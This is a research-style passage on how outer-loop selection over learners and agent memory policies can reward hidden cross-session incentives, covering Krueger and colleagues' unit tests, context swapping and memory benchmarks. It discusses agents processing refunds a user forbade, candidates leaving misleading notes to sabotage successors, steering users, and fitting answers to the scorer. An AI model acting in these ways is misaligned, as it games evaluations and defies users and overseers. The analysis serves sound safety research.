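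Many learners now failed. In the prediction task they guessed high for the steady target, and in the game they cooperated. Failures were more common with large populations (the experiments on the game used 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and with short intervals. Krueger and colleagues had expected both effects. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that does unusually well by helping its own future, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

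They also point out that population-based training controls its learners more closely than most outer loops do, because it acts many times during one training run and copies the parameters, which encode the behaviour. An outer loop that just chose learning rates could influence cooperation only indirectly.

### Why a one-step score favoured cooperation

Cooperating lowers the reward at every step, so it may seem odd that ranking learners on a single step's reward should favour it. The reward table explains why. Suppose that a learner cooperates with probability $c$ and that this probability hardly changes between one step and the next. Its expected reward at the last step is then

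$$c-\frac{c}{2}-\frac12=\frac{c-1}{2}.$$

The first term is the benefit of having probably cooperated one step earlier. The reward rises by 1/2 for each unit of $c$, so selection in the outer loop pushes $c$ up. In the inner loop, REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0 treats the previous action as fixed, so its slope is −1/2 and it pushes $c$ down. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

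Krueger and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. The first is that selection acts over a longer time scale. A learner keeps roughly the same parameters throughout an interval, so the ranking at the end reflects the consequences of its earlier actions. The second is a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state it inherited. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so it tends to be in the favourable state. This correlation would explain the surprising result that population-based training produced cooperation even with $T=1$, when the outer loop's horizon is no longer than the inner loop's.

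Krueger and colleagues illustrate the case of $T=1$ with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. Agent 1 switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over agent 2. At the next step, agent 2 earns 1/2 because it defects where its predecessor had cooperated. Agent 1 earns −1/2 because it defects after its own defection, so the outer loop overwrites agent 1 with agent 2. They note that the cycle then repeats.

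If the same rules continue and no other agent switches, agents 1 and 2 now both defect after a defection and earn −1/2, less than the three cooperators earn. The outer loop therefore turns one of them back into a cooperator, and two steps later it does the same to the other. Defectors do better than cooperators only while they can move into environments that cooperators have left in good condition.

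In the first of two control experiments that isolate the mechanisms, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that uses REINFORCE to maximize the summed reward of the last $T$ steps. Cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1. This agrees with the theory, because a policy gradient averages out reward carried over from earlier steps and responds only to reward the action causes. The longer time scale is therefore enough to produce failures, and an action's correlation with the past doesn't affect this kind of outer loop.

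The other control is a Q-learner with no outer loop. It estimates the reward that follows each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues used a discount factor of 0 and had the learner explore at random 10% of the time. If both previous actions were equally common, the estimate would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But a learner that mostly repeats its previous action mostly receives two of the rewards in the table, −1/2 for defecting after a defection and 0 for cooperating after cooperation. The two estimates can then end up almost equal, and cooperation persists.

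This happened in 10 of 30 runs, with both estimates near −0.07, while the other learners settled on defecting. The cooperation lasted in runs of 50,000 steps, although Krueger and colleagues had no proof that it would last forever. They gave the learner one artificial memory of a bad defection and set the initial state to cooperation. Without such a start, every learner defected. The control shows that the correlation can sustain cooperation by itself, but only under narrow conditions.

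### What the correlation implies for memory

The correlation matters to a designer who hopes to avoid cross-session pressure by scoring candidates on one session at a time. Suppose each candidate memory policy keeps its store from one round of the search to the next. A candidate that wrote useful notes in earlier rounds then starts each new session with a better store and so scores higher. With the numbers from the two-session example, its single-session score rises by 0.3 for each unit of note-writing, just as the total score did. Scoring one session therefore removes the pressure only if the candidate did not write the store that the session starts with. This is an inference from the toy result, and no published search over memory policies seems to have tested it.

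*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes a related problem in a benchmark for language-model agents. The benchmark groups sessions into series of four to six about the same people and objects. In some sessions, a simulated user mentions a fact and forbids the agent to act on it yet, and a later session tests whether the agent can use the fact. In early trials, some agents processed refunds in the session where the user had forbidden it, and the later session counted as a success because the refund was already in the database. The benchmark now counts a success only if the agent achieves the result during the session. Only 22 of 9,940 sessions were memory tests that began with the result already in place, and the benchmark involves no outer loop. But a search that used the earlier scoring rule would have rewarded policies for disobeying the user in a session where the disobedience brought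 no visible gain.

### A simulated news feed

The unit tests are so simple that a learner will almost certainly find the hidden strategy if its training rewards it. To test whether the effect persists in a more complex setting, Krueger and colleagues also built a model of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. A small neural network tries to predict the click. Showing an article increases that type of user's interest in the topic, and users of that type return more often when they find the article more interesting.

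Users in this simulation change no matter what the recommender does, so the experiment tests whether an outer loop makes them change more. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without an outer loop that replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best every ten steps. Recommenders were ranked only by the accuracy of their predictions. Copying made accuracy rise sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and made the interests drift further overall. After a few hundred steps, the site usually had only one type of user left.

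A better recommender could cause more drift simply because it shows people more of what they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared drift at equal accuracy. The recommenders trained with copying caused less drift than the ordinary ones below 60% accuracy and more drift above it. The researchers infer that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

This evidence is weaker than that from the unit tests. Drift raises accuracy because a site with one type of user is easy to predict, so accuracy isn't an independent measure of skill. The pattern also held only when the user types were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than their interests did. Still, the result suggests that an outer loop may affect weak and strong systems differently. A memory policy that rarely retrieves the right entry gains little from writing it,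 so selection may favour writing for later sessions only once retrieval works.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, *context swapping*, in which $N$ learners train in parallel in $N$ copies of the environment and each learner moves to the next copy after every step. If $N$ is larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round. A learner that cooperates still gives up reward, but the benefit goes to the competitor that enters the copy next.

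With context swapping, the learner's expected reward in the prisoner's dilemma becomes $\bar c-c/2-1/2$, where $\bar c$ is the average probability of cooperation among the learners that went before it. The slope with respect to $c$ is now −1/2, the same as for the short-sighted inner loop, so the outer loop no longer counteracts the inner loop. In the experiments, context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. It also prevented all of the Q-learners from settling on cooperation. The main exception was the smallest population with the shortest interval, 10 learners and $T=1$, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

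Swapping failed in the news simulation. Krueger and colleagues had doubted that it would suit this environment, because the copies of the site develop different audiences and a recommender that fits one may be wrong for another. Swapping mainly slowed the learning of recommenders trained without copying. When the outer loop was present, swapping made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed.

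### Swapping memory stores

Nobody seems to have tried context swapping on agents with memory, so this is inference. A designer could run every candidate policy through session 1, then give each candidate's store to a competitor for session 2. In the two-session example, writing the note would lower a candidate's own score by 0.1 in session 1 and raise a competitor's by 0.4 in session 2, so selection would remove note-writing.

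This removes the pressure towards hidden plans that span several sessions, but also the reason to write anything useful. The search would drop the line about the nut allergy as readily as a record of which users complain. As with a ready-made store, selection could still improve how candidates read notes.

Ranking would make the loss worse in a small pool, because a candidate's notes would also raise the scores of the rivals it has to beat. With five candidates, a note that lowers its writer's score by 0.1 and raises one competitor's by 0.4 also raises the average of the four rivals by 0.1, so the writer falls by 0.2 relative to them. With 20 candidates, it falls by about 0.12. A candidate could also rise in a small pool by leaving misleading notes for its successor, without lowering its own score. The designer would then have removed the incentive for candidates to help their own future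 but given them a reason to sabotage their successors.

The failure in the news simulation also suggests a practical difficulty. When candidates are whole programs, each may store its entries in its own format, which a competitor might be unable to read. Swapping would then measure compatibility rather than skill. Searching only over prompts and keeping the file format fixed would avoid most of this problem.

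A designer who wants useful notes without the hidden incentive could swap the stores and reward good notes separately, using the kind of overseer approval that Farquhar and colleagues add to short-sighted training. A reviewer could give points to entries that look useful for later sessions, and the search would add these points to each candidate's own score. Selection would then keep notes with an evident purpose, while a note whose benefit the reviewer could not see would get no points and still take time. The reviewer would have to judge the notes without seeing the results of later sessions, because using those results would bring back the pressure that swapping removed. Nobody appears to have tested this combination with an outer loop that selects prompts.

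### Later work and language models

Some researchers have since shared code that reproduces parts of the prisoner's dilemma experiment, but there seems to be no systematic independent replication and no published run of either unit test on a language model.

*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, an online post by a coauthor of the 2020 paper, proposes such a run but reports no results. The main difficulty is that the unit tests evaluate learning algorithms, whereas a pretrained language model has already been trained and still has to learn the goal of the game somehow. Explaining the game in a prompt is easy, but a failure would be hard to interpret, since the model might only be imitating the far-sighted people in its training text. The post instead recommends fine-tuning the model on the game with short-sighted reinforcement learning, and describes a failure there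 as fairly strong evidence that the model is malign. It also warns that a capable model might recognize the test, because the paper is probably in its training data.

A search over prompts is a learning algorithm, so the unit test would suit it better than it suits a finished model. An agent could play the game under a candidate prompt while the outer loop scores only the last step and a reflector rewrites the prompt. A language model that reads the reward table may well cooperate before any selection, so the experiment would need a comparison group. Running the same search with context swapping would show how much of the cooperation came from the outer loop.

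Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that, under broad conditions, Q-learners that play the game against each other learn a cooperative policy of repeating an action that went well and switching after one that went badly. This supports the general finding that Q-learning can lead to cooperation, but the setting differs from an agent that plays against its own past.

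*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes how ordinary retraining can lengthen a system's horizon without a population of learners. A recommender may learn to predict the long-term result of showing each item, such as whether the user will stay with the service. It shows the item with the best prediction, collects new data and trains again. Each round of training estimates the long-term results of the current behaviour, and each deployment improves on that behaviour. Under simple conditions, repeated rounds should converge to the policy that full reinforcement learning would find. The paper attributes this point to conversations with practitioners and concludes that the effective horizon of such a system is the longest one in its metrics. A team that revises its memory prompt every month based on later user ratings may be doing something similar, though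 more crudely.

*Non-myopia stories* is an online essay that collects arguments for why an AI system might start to care about the future. It leaves open whether tuning by hand involves enough selection to matter and suggests studying the question empirically.

### From copied parameters to copied prompts

Population-based training copies a learner's parameters, which determine whether it cooperates, so it copies the behaviour too. A search over prompts keeps the language model fixed, but the memory policy determines much of what the agent writes, so copying the policy also copies the behaviour. Such a search therefore resembles the strong outer loop in these experiments more than it resembles the tuning of a learning rate.

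Prompt selection may meet less resistance than selection did in the unit tests. There, the inner loop kept pushing the learners towards defection between rounds of selection, and the outer loop had to reverse this. In a memory search, the inner loop doesn't change the model's weights, so only the reflector's later edits and the immediate burden of writing to memory can weaken an instruction to save health facts.

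Other differences make the toy experiments a poor guide to the strength of the pressure. Cooperation always returned twice the reward it gave up, at the very next step, whereas a note about an allergy may help once in many sessions or never. The learners in the game differed mainly in a single number, which made that difference easy to select on. Memory policies differ in hundreds of lines of text and code, and most of the variation in their scores is unrelated to any particular kind of note. The failures were also most common in populations of hundreds of learners with frequent copying, while the M★ search proposes 20 programs in total.

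Every learner in the game also started with some probability of cooperating, so selection always had some cooperation to act on. A search over text can select a habit only after some candidate produces it. For a subtle habit, such as steering difficult users towards easier requests, either the reflector would have to propose an instruction for it or the model would have to develop it under a different instruction.

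The experiments mainly show that the effect is possible. An outer loop that scored only a single step reversed what short-sighted training had taught. A multi-session benchmark includes later sessions in its score, so it should favour useful memory writes more directly than the game's one-step score favoured cooperation. The results are not evidence about motives, since a learner with one parameter cannot plan. Cooperation spread because the learners that cooperated had inherited better states, and a memory policy could likewise spread because of its later benefits even if no model foresaw them.

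## What a memory write can affect in each benchmark

A search over memory policies can select for an effect of a memory write only if the benchmark allows that effect. Most memory benchmarks consist of recorded conversations followed by questions, so a write in session 1 may change an answer at the end but cannot change what anybody says in session 2. A few newer benchmarks replace the recording with a simulated user or a changeable environment, so a write can affect the score in other ways.

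### Recorded conversations

Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) created LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about them, in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. They gave each of two language-model agents a personality and a timeline of up to 25 connected events, let them chat over many sessions, and had human annotators correct inconsistencies. The paper describes 50 conversations of about 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but current projects use ten longer ones. *AMA* (2026), a paper on a memory system, reports an average of 27.2 sessions and 16,600 tokens per conversation. *MemMark* (2026), a paper on watermarks for agent memories, reports 1,986 questions in total.

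The agent under test takes no part in these conversations, because other models wrote both sides in advance. In the M★ search of Pan and colleagues, the agent turns each session into a structured entry, and the candidate program stores it. For each question, the agent composes a query, reads what the program returns and answers. Without a store, the agent scored 0.036 out of 1, so nearly all of its score depends on the memory.

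Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, built a similar test for assistants that talk to a user. Human experts edited 500 questions and split each answer into pieces of evidence. A language model playing the user then brought up each piece during a conversation about something else, for example by mentioning a newly bought car while asking for help with car insurance. The researchers mixed these sessions in with unrelated ones. The tested system receives the sessions one by one in date order and gets the question after the last one. The short histories have about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens, and the long ones 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens.

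The user mentions the evidence only in passing, as with the nut allergy, which makes the writing stage difficult. Wu and colleagues tested two commercial assistants in August 2024, using histories of only three to six sessions that human annotators typed in. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered 58% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o with the full history in its prompt answered 92%. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on. Coze, the other assistant, often failed to save what the user had said indirectly.

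### A score that comes entirely from the end

Only the last session of a recorded benchmark is scored, so $r_1$ to $r_{K-1}$ are zero and $J=\mathbb{E}[r_K]$. In the two-session example, writing the note would therefore no longer lower the score by 0.1, and the slope of the score would rise from 0.3 to 0.4. One softmax draw from the five candidates would raise the average probability of writing from 0.50 to 0.78, compared with 0.73 when the first session also counts.

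Recorded benchmarks thus favor writing more than a test that also graded the lunch plan would. They also don't penalize saving details that a user would rather keep private. The main penalty for writing too much comes at retrieval, when surplus entries compete with the right one for space in the prompt. Pan and colleagues weaken this penalty during their search. To save money, they store only some of the sessions, choosing those most similar to the questions they will score. Each candidate processes fewer irrelevant sessions than it would in use, so it has less to gain from writing selectively.

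### From an answer to a number

Maharana and colleagues scored answers by F1, a measure of word overlap. Pan and colleagues compute it after removing capitals, punctuation and articles:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{words shared}}{\text{words in the output}+\text{words in the expected answer}}.$$

If the expected answer is "7 May 2023", the correct reply "She went there on 7 May 2023" shares three words with it and has an F1 of $6/10=0.60$. The wrong answer "8 May 2023" shares two and scores $4/6\approx0.67$. A search that uses F1 therefore favours policies that store dates in the format of the answer key and make the agent reply in fragments. Pan and colleagues instruct their reflector to adjust the agent's output format as well as its memory, so the search can raise its score this way without improving what the agent remembers.

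Many projects therefore use a language model to judge whether the output means the same as the expected answer. The choice of scorer greatly affects the score. In the tests of Pan and colleagues, the memory system Mem0 scored 0.373 on F1 and 0.54 from the judge on the same 100 questions. The best M★ program beat it on both measures, so its advantage was not only in wording.

A judge's repeated mistakes can affect which prompts and architectures are selected. If the judge tends to accept vague answers, or lists that happen to include the right item, selection will favour systems that produce them. The judge prompt of Pan and colleagues contains the expected answer and the agent's output but not the question, so the judge has little context when the expected answer is short. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) reports the mean and standard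 deviation of three runs of a GPT-4o mini judge. Repeated runs show how much the verdicts vary, but they cannot reveal a bias that is present in every run.

Wu and colleagues found that their GPT-4o judge agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. The remaining errors would be harmless noise if they were random, but if they were concentrated on one style of answer, a search that tried many styles could find them.

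Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because the agent outputs an option number, and a program checks whether it exactly matches the answer key. However, an agent can earn points by guessing.

### Which questions count

*AMA* divides the LoCoMo questions that most projects use into 841 that need a single fact, 321 about time, 282 that combine several facts and 96 that also need general knowledge. An average over all of them weights each category by its share, so a memory-writing habit that improves single-fact answers by 0.1 raises the average by 0.055, while one that improves answers about time by 0.1 raises it by 0.021.

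The M★ results fit this pattern. Pan and colleagues report that their best program scored an F1 of 0.51 on "open-domain" questions, against 0.43 for Mem0, but only 0.19 on questions about time, where one baseline reached 0.38. They conclude that optimizing an aggregate objective can neglect rarer or harder categories. But their category labels are probably wrong. They count 55 of their 100 test questions as open-domain, whereas *AMA* puts that category at 6% and single-fact questions at 55%. If the questions they label open-domain are really single-fact questions, the program improved mostly in the category with the most weight.

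The number of questions per conversation also matters. LoCoMo has about 199 for a conversation of nearly 600 turns, or one for every three turns, so almost any stored personal detail may earn points. This probably overstates the value of saving incidental details, since few users will later ask about so much of what they said. LongMemEval has only one question per history, so a policy must save facts without any sign of which one will matter. This is more realistic but expensive to run, because scoring 50 questions means processing 50 histories of 115,000 tokens each.

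LoCoMo also includes 446 adversarial questions that the conversation doesn't answer. Maharana and colleagues found that models with long contexts did especially badly on them, often by attributing an event to the wrong speaker. Most later projects leave these questions out. Pan and colleagues omit them because they test refusal rather than retrieval. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) says that most of the systems it compares do not support them, and *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) describes them as outside the standard setting. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) omits them to follow prior work.

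These are reasonable grounds for leaving the questions out when comparing retrieval methods, but in a search the omission changes which policies are favoured. Suppose an agent finds nothing relevant for 20% of the answerable questions and all of the unanswerable ones, and its guesses are right 10% of the time when an answer exists. On the 1,540 answerable questions, guessing in these cases earns about 31 points and declining earns none, so selection favours a policy that always guesses. On all 1,986 questions, guessing would still earn about 31 points, but declining would earn 446.

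Of LongMemEval's 500 questions, 30 are unanswerable. Under the same assumptions, a policy that declines to answer them would score about four percentage points higher than one that guesses. A search that scores each candidate on 50 questions would often miss this difference because its standard error is about seven points.

The choice of questions also determines whether deleting old entries improves the score. Wu and colleagues point out that LoCoMo does not test how a system handles changes in a user's circumstances, so selecting a policy on it does little to favor replacing old facts. LongMemEval includes such changes, along with questions about dates that reward keeping the older record. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, present a benchmark that feeds long texts to the agent in pieces. In one part, a contradictory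 version follows a true fact, and the agent's instructions are to trust the later one. Overwriting is the right policy there, but in a real conversation the later statement may be a mistake or a joke.

### Answer keys, versions and histories that fit in the prompt

Papers on these benchmarks do not always refer to the same data. Hu and colleagues list 7,512 questions for LoCoMo, *MemMark* lists 1,986, and *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* still describes 50 conversations. This also makes scores hard to compare. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a paper on personalization, collects published LoCoMo results, including 87.9% for humans and the 91.6 that Mem0's developer reported for its production system. The human score comes from the original paper, which used F1, so the difference may reflect scoring methods rather than memory.

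Errors in the answer key also limit what small score differences can mean. In *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026), two people answered 100 of the benchmark's questions from the relevant facts. They matched the key on 96 and 94 questions and agreed with each other on 92. Some of the mismatches are surely human error, but a search that prefers one candidate to another for a one-point lead is relying on a difference smaller than this disagreement.

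When a history fits in the prompt, a policy can do well without being selective about what it saves. Hu and colleagues argue that conversations as short as LoCoMo's no longer challenge current models, some of which accept more than a million tokens. The short version of LongMemEval also fits in such a model's prompt. A program that stores every word and returns all of it may then beat any selective policy on accuracy, as the full history did in the tests of Ding and colleagues. A search will favor compression only if cost or the length of the returned text is limited. The M★ search limits returned text to 3,000 characters, or roughly 750 tokens, which is less than a twentieth of one LoCoMo conversation.

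A model may still struggle to use a history that fits in its context window. In 2024, GPT-4o answered 87% of the LongMemEval questions when it saw only the relevant sessions and 61% when it saw the whole short history. Cheng and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models when facts about the user kept changing. All the models chose well when the prompt stated the current facts, but most fell to less than half that accuracy as the conversations grew longer.

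### A simulated user who can reply

AMemGym is meant to test assistants in conversations they take part in. A language model first generates a user, ten questions this user might want advice on, and the facts that good advice depends on, such as how much time she has to cook for a potluck. It then plans how these facts change over ten periods. Each session opens with a scripted message that indirectly reveals some of the facts. Another model then plays the user and responds to the assistant. There are 20 users, each with about 47 short sessions.

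After every period the assistant answers all ten questions by choosing among four to seven options, and the right option depends on the user's current circumstances. Cheng and colleagues convert the accuracy $S$ into a memory score,

$$S_{\text{memory}}=\frac{S-S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{UB}}-S_{\text{random}}},$$

where $S_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy of guessing and $S_{\text{UB}}$ is the accuracy when the prompt contains the true facts. An assistant that has forgotten everything still has to choose an option, so this design does not reward declining to answer either.

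Under the script, the simulated user has to continue the conversation and may not reveal any of the tracked facts after the opening message, even if the assistant asks. The facts, the test questions and the user's return are fixed in advance, so an assistant can't raise its score by driving away difficult users, as Krueger and colleagues' news recommender could, or by persuading them to want something simpler.

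Memory can still affect later sessions through the assistant's replies, which become part of the history. For example, an assistant that remembers a volunteer's limited mobility may mention it when giving advice, which gives the memory system another chance to save the fact. In a recorded conversation, another model has already written the replies, so the memory system being tested can't change them.

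Reply length also matters in AMemGym, where conversations averaged 60,000 to 140,000 tokens, depending on the model. An assistant that replies briefly has less text to search later. The score covers only the multiple-choice answers, so curt or unhelpful replies are not penalized. A memory entry claiming that the user likes one-sentence answers would shorten every later session, so selection could favour it even if it were false. This follows from the scoring rule. Cheng and colleagues ran a small prompt search in this environment but did not test for the effect.

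Cheng and colleagues tested whether memory set-ups rank differently in live and recorded conversations. They ran ten set-ups live, then replayed GPT-4.1's conversations with the simulated users to each one. The best set-up in live conversation retrieved 30 entries and had a memory score of 0.291, but in the replay it scored 0.253 and fell to fourth place. A developer who chose by replay would have picked a variant that retrieved only 10 entries, which scored 0.275 live.

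The loss of 0.016 is modest. Repeated runs of four models without a memory system varied by 0.003 to 0.010, and there are no such figures for the memory set-ups. The comparison also mixes two causes, because the memory set-ups ran on GPT-4.1 mini while a stronger model had produced the replayed conversations. Still, the result suggests that the best settings depend on what produced the dialogue. Cost is a weak reason to use recorded conversations, since simulating a user with GPT-4.1 cost about $0.17, while running it as the assistant cost about $13.

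### Tasks in which actions have consequences

Pan and colleagues also ran their search on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds, cleans, heats and moves objects in a simulated house. The program fills the memory store from records of expert play, and the agent then has 50 steps to complete a new task. What the agent reads from the store affects its actions, which change the room. The game checks whether the task was completed, so the agent can't improve its score through well-chosen wording. However, the agent completed 74% of the tasks in unfamiliar rooms without any memory, which leaves less room for a memory policy to improve results than in LoCoMo. Each game is also separate, so the agent's actions in one don't make the next easier.

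Such carry-over requires a world that persists between sessions, like the database in *When Does Memory Help?*. At first, refunds issued too early in that database counted as successes in later sessions. A benchmark's environment can therefore create an incentive to make later tasks easier, even if the memory store contains nothing unusual.

### Incentives in each design

| Test | Storing facts | Fitting text to the scorer | Steering the user | Making later tasks easier |
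|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo scored by F1 | Strong, including minor details | Strong, through short answers in the key's wording | Impossible | Impossible |
| LongMemEval | Strong, including changed facts | Depends on the judge's errors | Impossible | Impossible |
| AMemGym | Strong, for current facts | Weak, because answers are option numbers | Limited to the follow-up messages | Possible, through short or repetitive replies |
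| ALFWorld with expert records | Mostly useful procedures | None, because the game checks success | No user | None between games |

A benchmark with a fixed transcript cannot reward a policy for influencing what users say, which tasks they bring or whether they return. Better notes can make the final questions easier to answer, but they cannot change the questions. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to influence users is not present, so a longer search or a larger population would not reveal it.

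Scoring on a fixed transcript cannot penalise such influence either. If a reflector added an instruction to record which users complain, the LoCoMo score would hardly change, so selection would neither favour the instruction nor remove it. The instruction could still spread as part of a program that scored well for other reasons. Its effect on users would first appear after deployment, when the agent's replies began to shape the conversations it later had to remember.

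## Experiments that search over memory code and architecture

The published searches over memory code test their candidates on recorded conversations or on separate tasks, so selection can favour useful notes but has little opportunity to favour notes that steer a user. M★, ALMA and MemEvolve are three such searches described in enough detail to follow step by step. All three keep the agent's model fixed while a language model rewrites the Python code that fills and reads the memory store. They differ in which sessions count towards the score and in how much a candidate can do in the sessions when it writes to memory.

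### How M★ builds and tests a program

Pan and colleagues represent a memory policy as one Python file with three parts. The *Schema* lists the fields of an entry and of a query. The *Logic* is the code that stores and retrieves entries. The *Instruction* consists of four pieces of text for the agent's prompts. Three are instructions on what to extract from a session, how to phrase a query and how to answer, and the fourth is advice that always accompanies what the program retrieves.

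For the nut allergy, a Schema might have fields for a person, a fact and a topic. After the session about the office lunch, the agent would enter "user", "allergic to nuts" and "health", and the Logic would save the entry. When the user later asks for a cake recipe, the agent would fill in a query form and the Logic would return the best-matching text.

The procedure makes the agent fill in one entry after every session, so the agent never decides whether to write. It answers questions only after the last session, so writing entries cannot disrupt another task. Selection can therefore change what an entry contains and how the program stores and retrieves it, but not how readily the agent takes notes.

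The search starts from three simple programs. The first cuts the text of each session into pieces of up to 500 characters and returns the five closest in meaning to the query. The second keeps the whole text and asks a model to summarize the parts relevant to the query. The third extracts a general lesson and a specific fact from each session, then answers every query with the same two lists, each cut off after 500 characters. If an edited program crashes, the search returns it to the reflector with the error message, up to three times.

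### What the reflector sees

Before each edit, the search tests the program drawn from the pool on five new questions. It picks two of the poor answers, favouring the worst, and gives the reflector the question, the agent's query, the text the program returned, the reply, the expected answer and the score for each. The reflector also gets the program's debugging output, sample writes, other programs from the pool, and a log of earlier edits with the score change after each. Over 20 rounds, the reflector sees about 40 failures.

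The reflector assigns blame informally, and this works better for correcting how a program reads memory than how it writes it. If the agent suggests marzipan, the reflector can see the failed search but not whether the store contained the allergy. The sample writes would help only if they happened to include the lunch session, and Pan and colleagues describe them as examples of how writing works, without linking them to the failed questions. A program could print its entries to the debugging output, but only if an earlier edit had added code to do so.

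The log of edits instead assigns credit by recording how the total score changed after each edit. It marks the edits that lowered the score, with an instruction not to repeat them. The score changes are measured rather than guessed, but they are noisy, so the reflector may learn to avoid a good edit that got an unlucky score.

### Scores on LoCoMo

On 100 LoCoMo questions not used in the search, the best program scored an F1 of 0.459, compared with 0.373 for Mem0, the strongest of the existing systems. A language model judged 61 of the program's answers correct and 54 of Mem0's. If the two systems' errors were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 7 answers. It is probably somewhat smaller because both systems answered the same questions.

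The five repeated searches (mean 0.421, standard deviation 0.042) scored from 0.364 to 0.463, and four of them beat Mem0. The 0.459 in the main comparison is the second-highest of these scores, so the mean is a better estimate of the score a developer would get from a single search. One search took about five hours and cost about $25.

The score that the search optimized was a poor guide to how well a run did on unseen questions. The winning programs scored between 0.273 and 0.333 on the questions used for selection, and the run with the lowest selection score scored highest on the unseen questions. Five runs are too few to establish a pattern.

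Pan and colleagues also removed parts of the method in turn.

| Version of the search | F1 on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| Full search, main run | 0.459 |
| Full search, mean of five runs | 0.421 |
| Always edit the highest-scoring program in the pool | 0.381 |
| Edit the code but not the instructions | 0.353 |
| Keep no pool and edit only the current best program | 0.318 |
| Edit the instructions but not the code | 0.256 |
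| Plain vector search, no evolution | 0.256 |

The reduced versions have one score each, so it is safest to compare them with the full search's five-run mean. Always editing the best program scored within one standard deviation of that mean, which is weak evidence that the softmax draw helps. Editing only the code scored slightly below the worst of the five full runs. Editing only the instructions lowered the score by too much to attribute to chance.

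That last result is only limited evidence that rewriting prompts does nothing for memory. The version that edits only instructions keeps the code of the plain vector search program, which ignores the entry that the agent fills in and stores the raw text of the session. Rewriting the instruction on what to extract therefore could not change the store, so the experiment put no cross-session pressure on writes. It provides little evidence about agents whose prompts control what they save.

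The same result counts against one worry about F1, that a search could raise its score by fitting the form of its answers to the answer key. In this version the reflector could still rewrite the answering instruction, and the score did not improve. But once the code could change as well, evolving the instructions added about 0.1.

On the project's web page, *Every Task Deserves Its Own Memory Harness*, Pan, Liu and colleagues argue that any change in score is due to the memory because the agent stays fixed. This is true only if "memory" includes the instructions on how to answer, since some of the gain may come from the agent answering better from the same retrieved text.

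### What the winning program stores

The best LoCoMo program stores every session in both a relational database, which holds entries in a table with named columns, and a vector database, which finds text with a similar meaning. Each entry has seven fields, including participants, organizations, activities, named entities, key facts and "relation facts" (short subject-verb-object statements).

To answer a query, the program fetches the 24 most similar passages from the vector database. It scores passages by similarity and by the words they share with the query, and adds points if the person in the query took part in the conversation. It takes at most two passages from each source and returns a list of candidate facts followed by session excerpts.

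Some of these features record what happened in a session, and others prepare for the questions that the benchmark asks.

| Feature | Records the past | Prepares for expected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts from the sessions | Yes | No |
| Key facts | Yes | Partly, since a short fact can serve as an answer |
| Relation facts | Yes | Partly, since the answer may be the object of the sentence |
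| Labels for people, organizations and activities | Yes | Partly, since they suit questions about who did what |
| Extra points for the person in the query | No | Yes, for questions that name a speaker |
| At most two passages from one source | No | Yes, for questions that combine several sessions |
| Candidate facts at the top of the result | No | Yes, for a scorer that compares words |

The bonus for a person shows how closely a program can fit its benchmark. The most similar passage gets 1.25 points for its rank and the 24th gets about 0.05. A passage in which the named person took part gets another 1.2 points, as much as the difference between the first and 24th ranks. This makes sense on LoCoMo because M★ puts sessions from different conversations into a single store, so a name helps to find the right conversation. In the store of an assistant with one user, almost every entry would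 involve the same person, so the bonus would raise nearly all the scores equally and make little difference.

The features that serve only the expected questions are all in the reading code. The writing code keeps the original text and adds an index to it, so the program makes few choices about what to save. Selection seems to have acted mainly on how the program organizes and finds information. The program scored only 0.19 on questions about time, compared with 0.29 for plain vector search. The six fields listed above do not include a date, although the seventh field or the stored text may well contain dates.

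In the searches on other benchmarks, what the programs store depends more on how answers are graded. In HealthBench, a model grades answers to medical questions against a checklist written by medical professionals. The best programs file their entries by clinical topic, signs of urgency, features of the patient and safety notes relevant to the checklist. For a benchmark of legal questions, the best program has 22 fields, including governing rules and counterarguments. It scored 0.660, compared with 0.568 for the best alternative. These entries store knowledge in a form that helps later answers earn points, which may also be what a doctor or lawyer would want if the checklists are good.

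### A written rule that selection ignored

For ALFWorld, a household game, M★ produced a smaller program with a single relational database. The database has eight fields, including the target object, its required state, a hint for action and a typical way to fail. When a new game begins, the program finds the six most relevant entries, and a model turns them into step-by-step guidance. In unfamiliar rooms, the agent completed 88.1% of the games with this program and 85.7% with GEPA, a method that rewrites only prompts. The game counts by category add up to 42, so these figures correspond to 37 and 36 games. In familiar rooms, M★ completed 70% and GEPA with vector search completed 82%.

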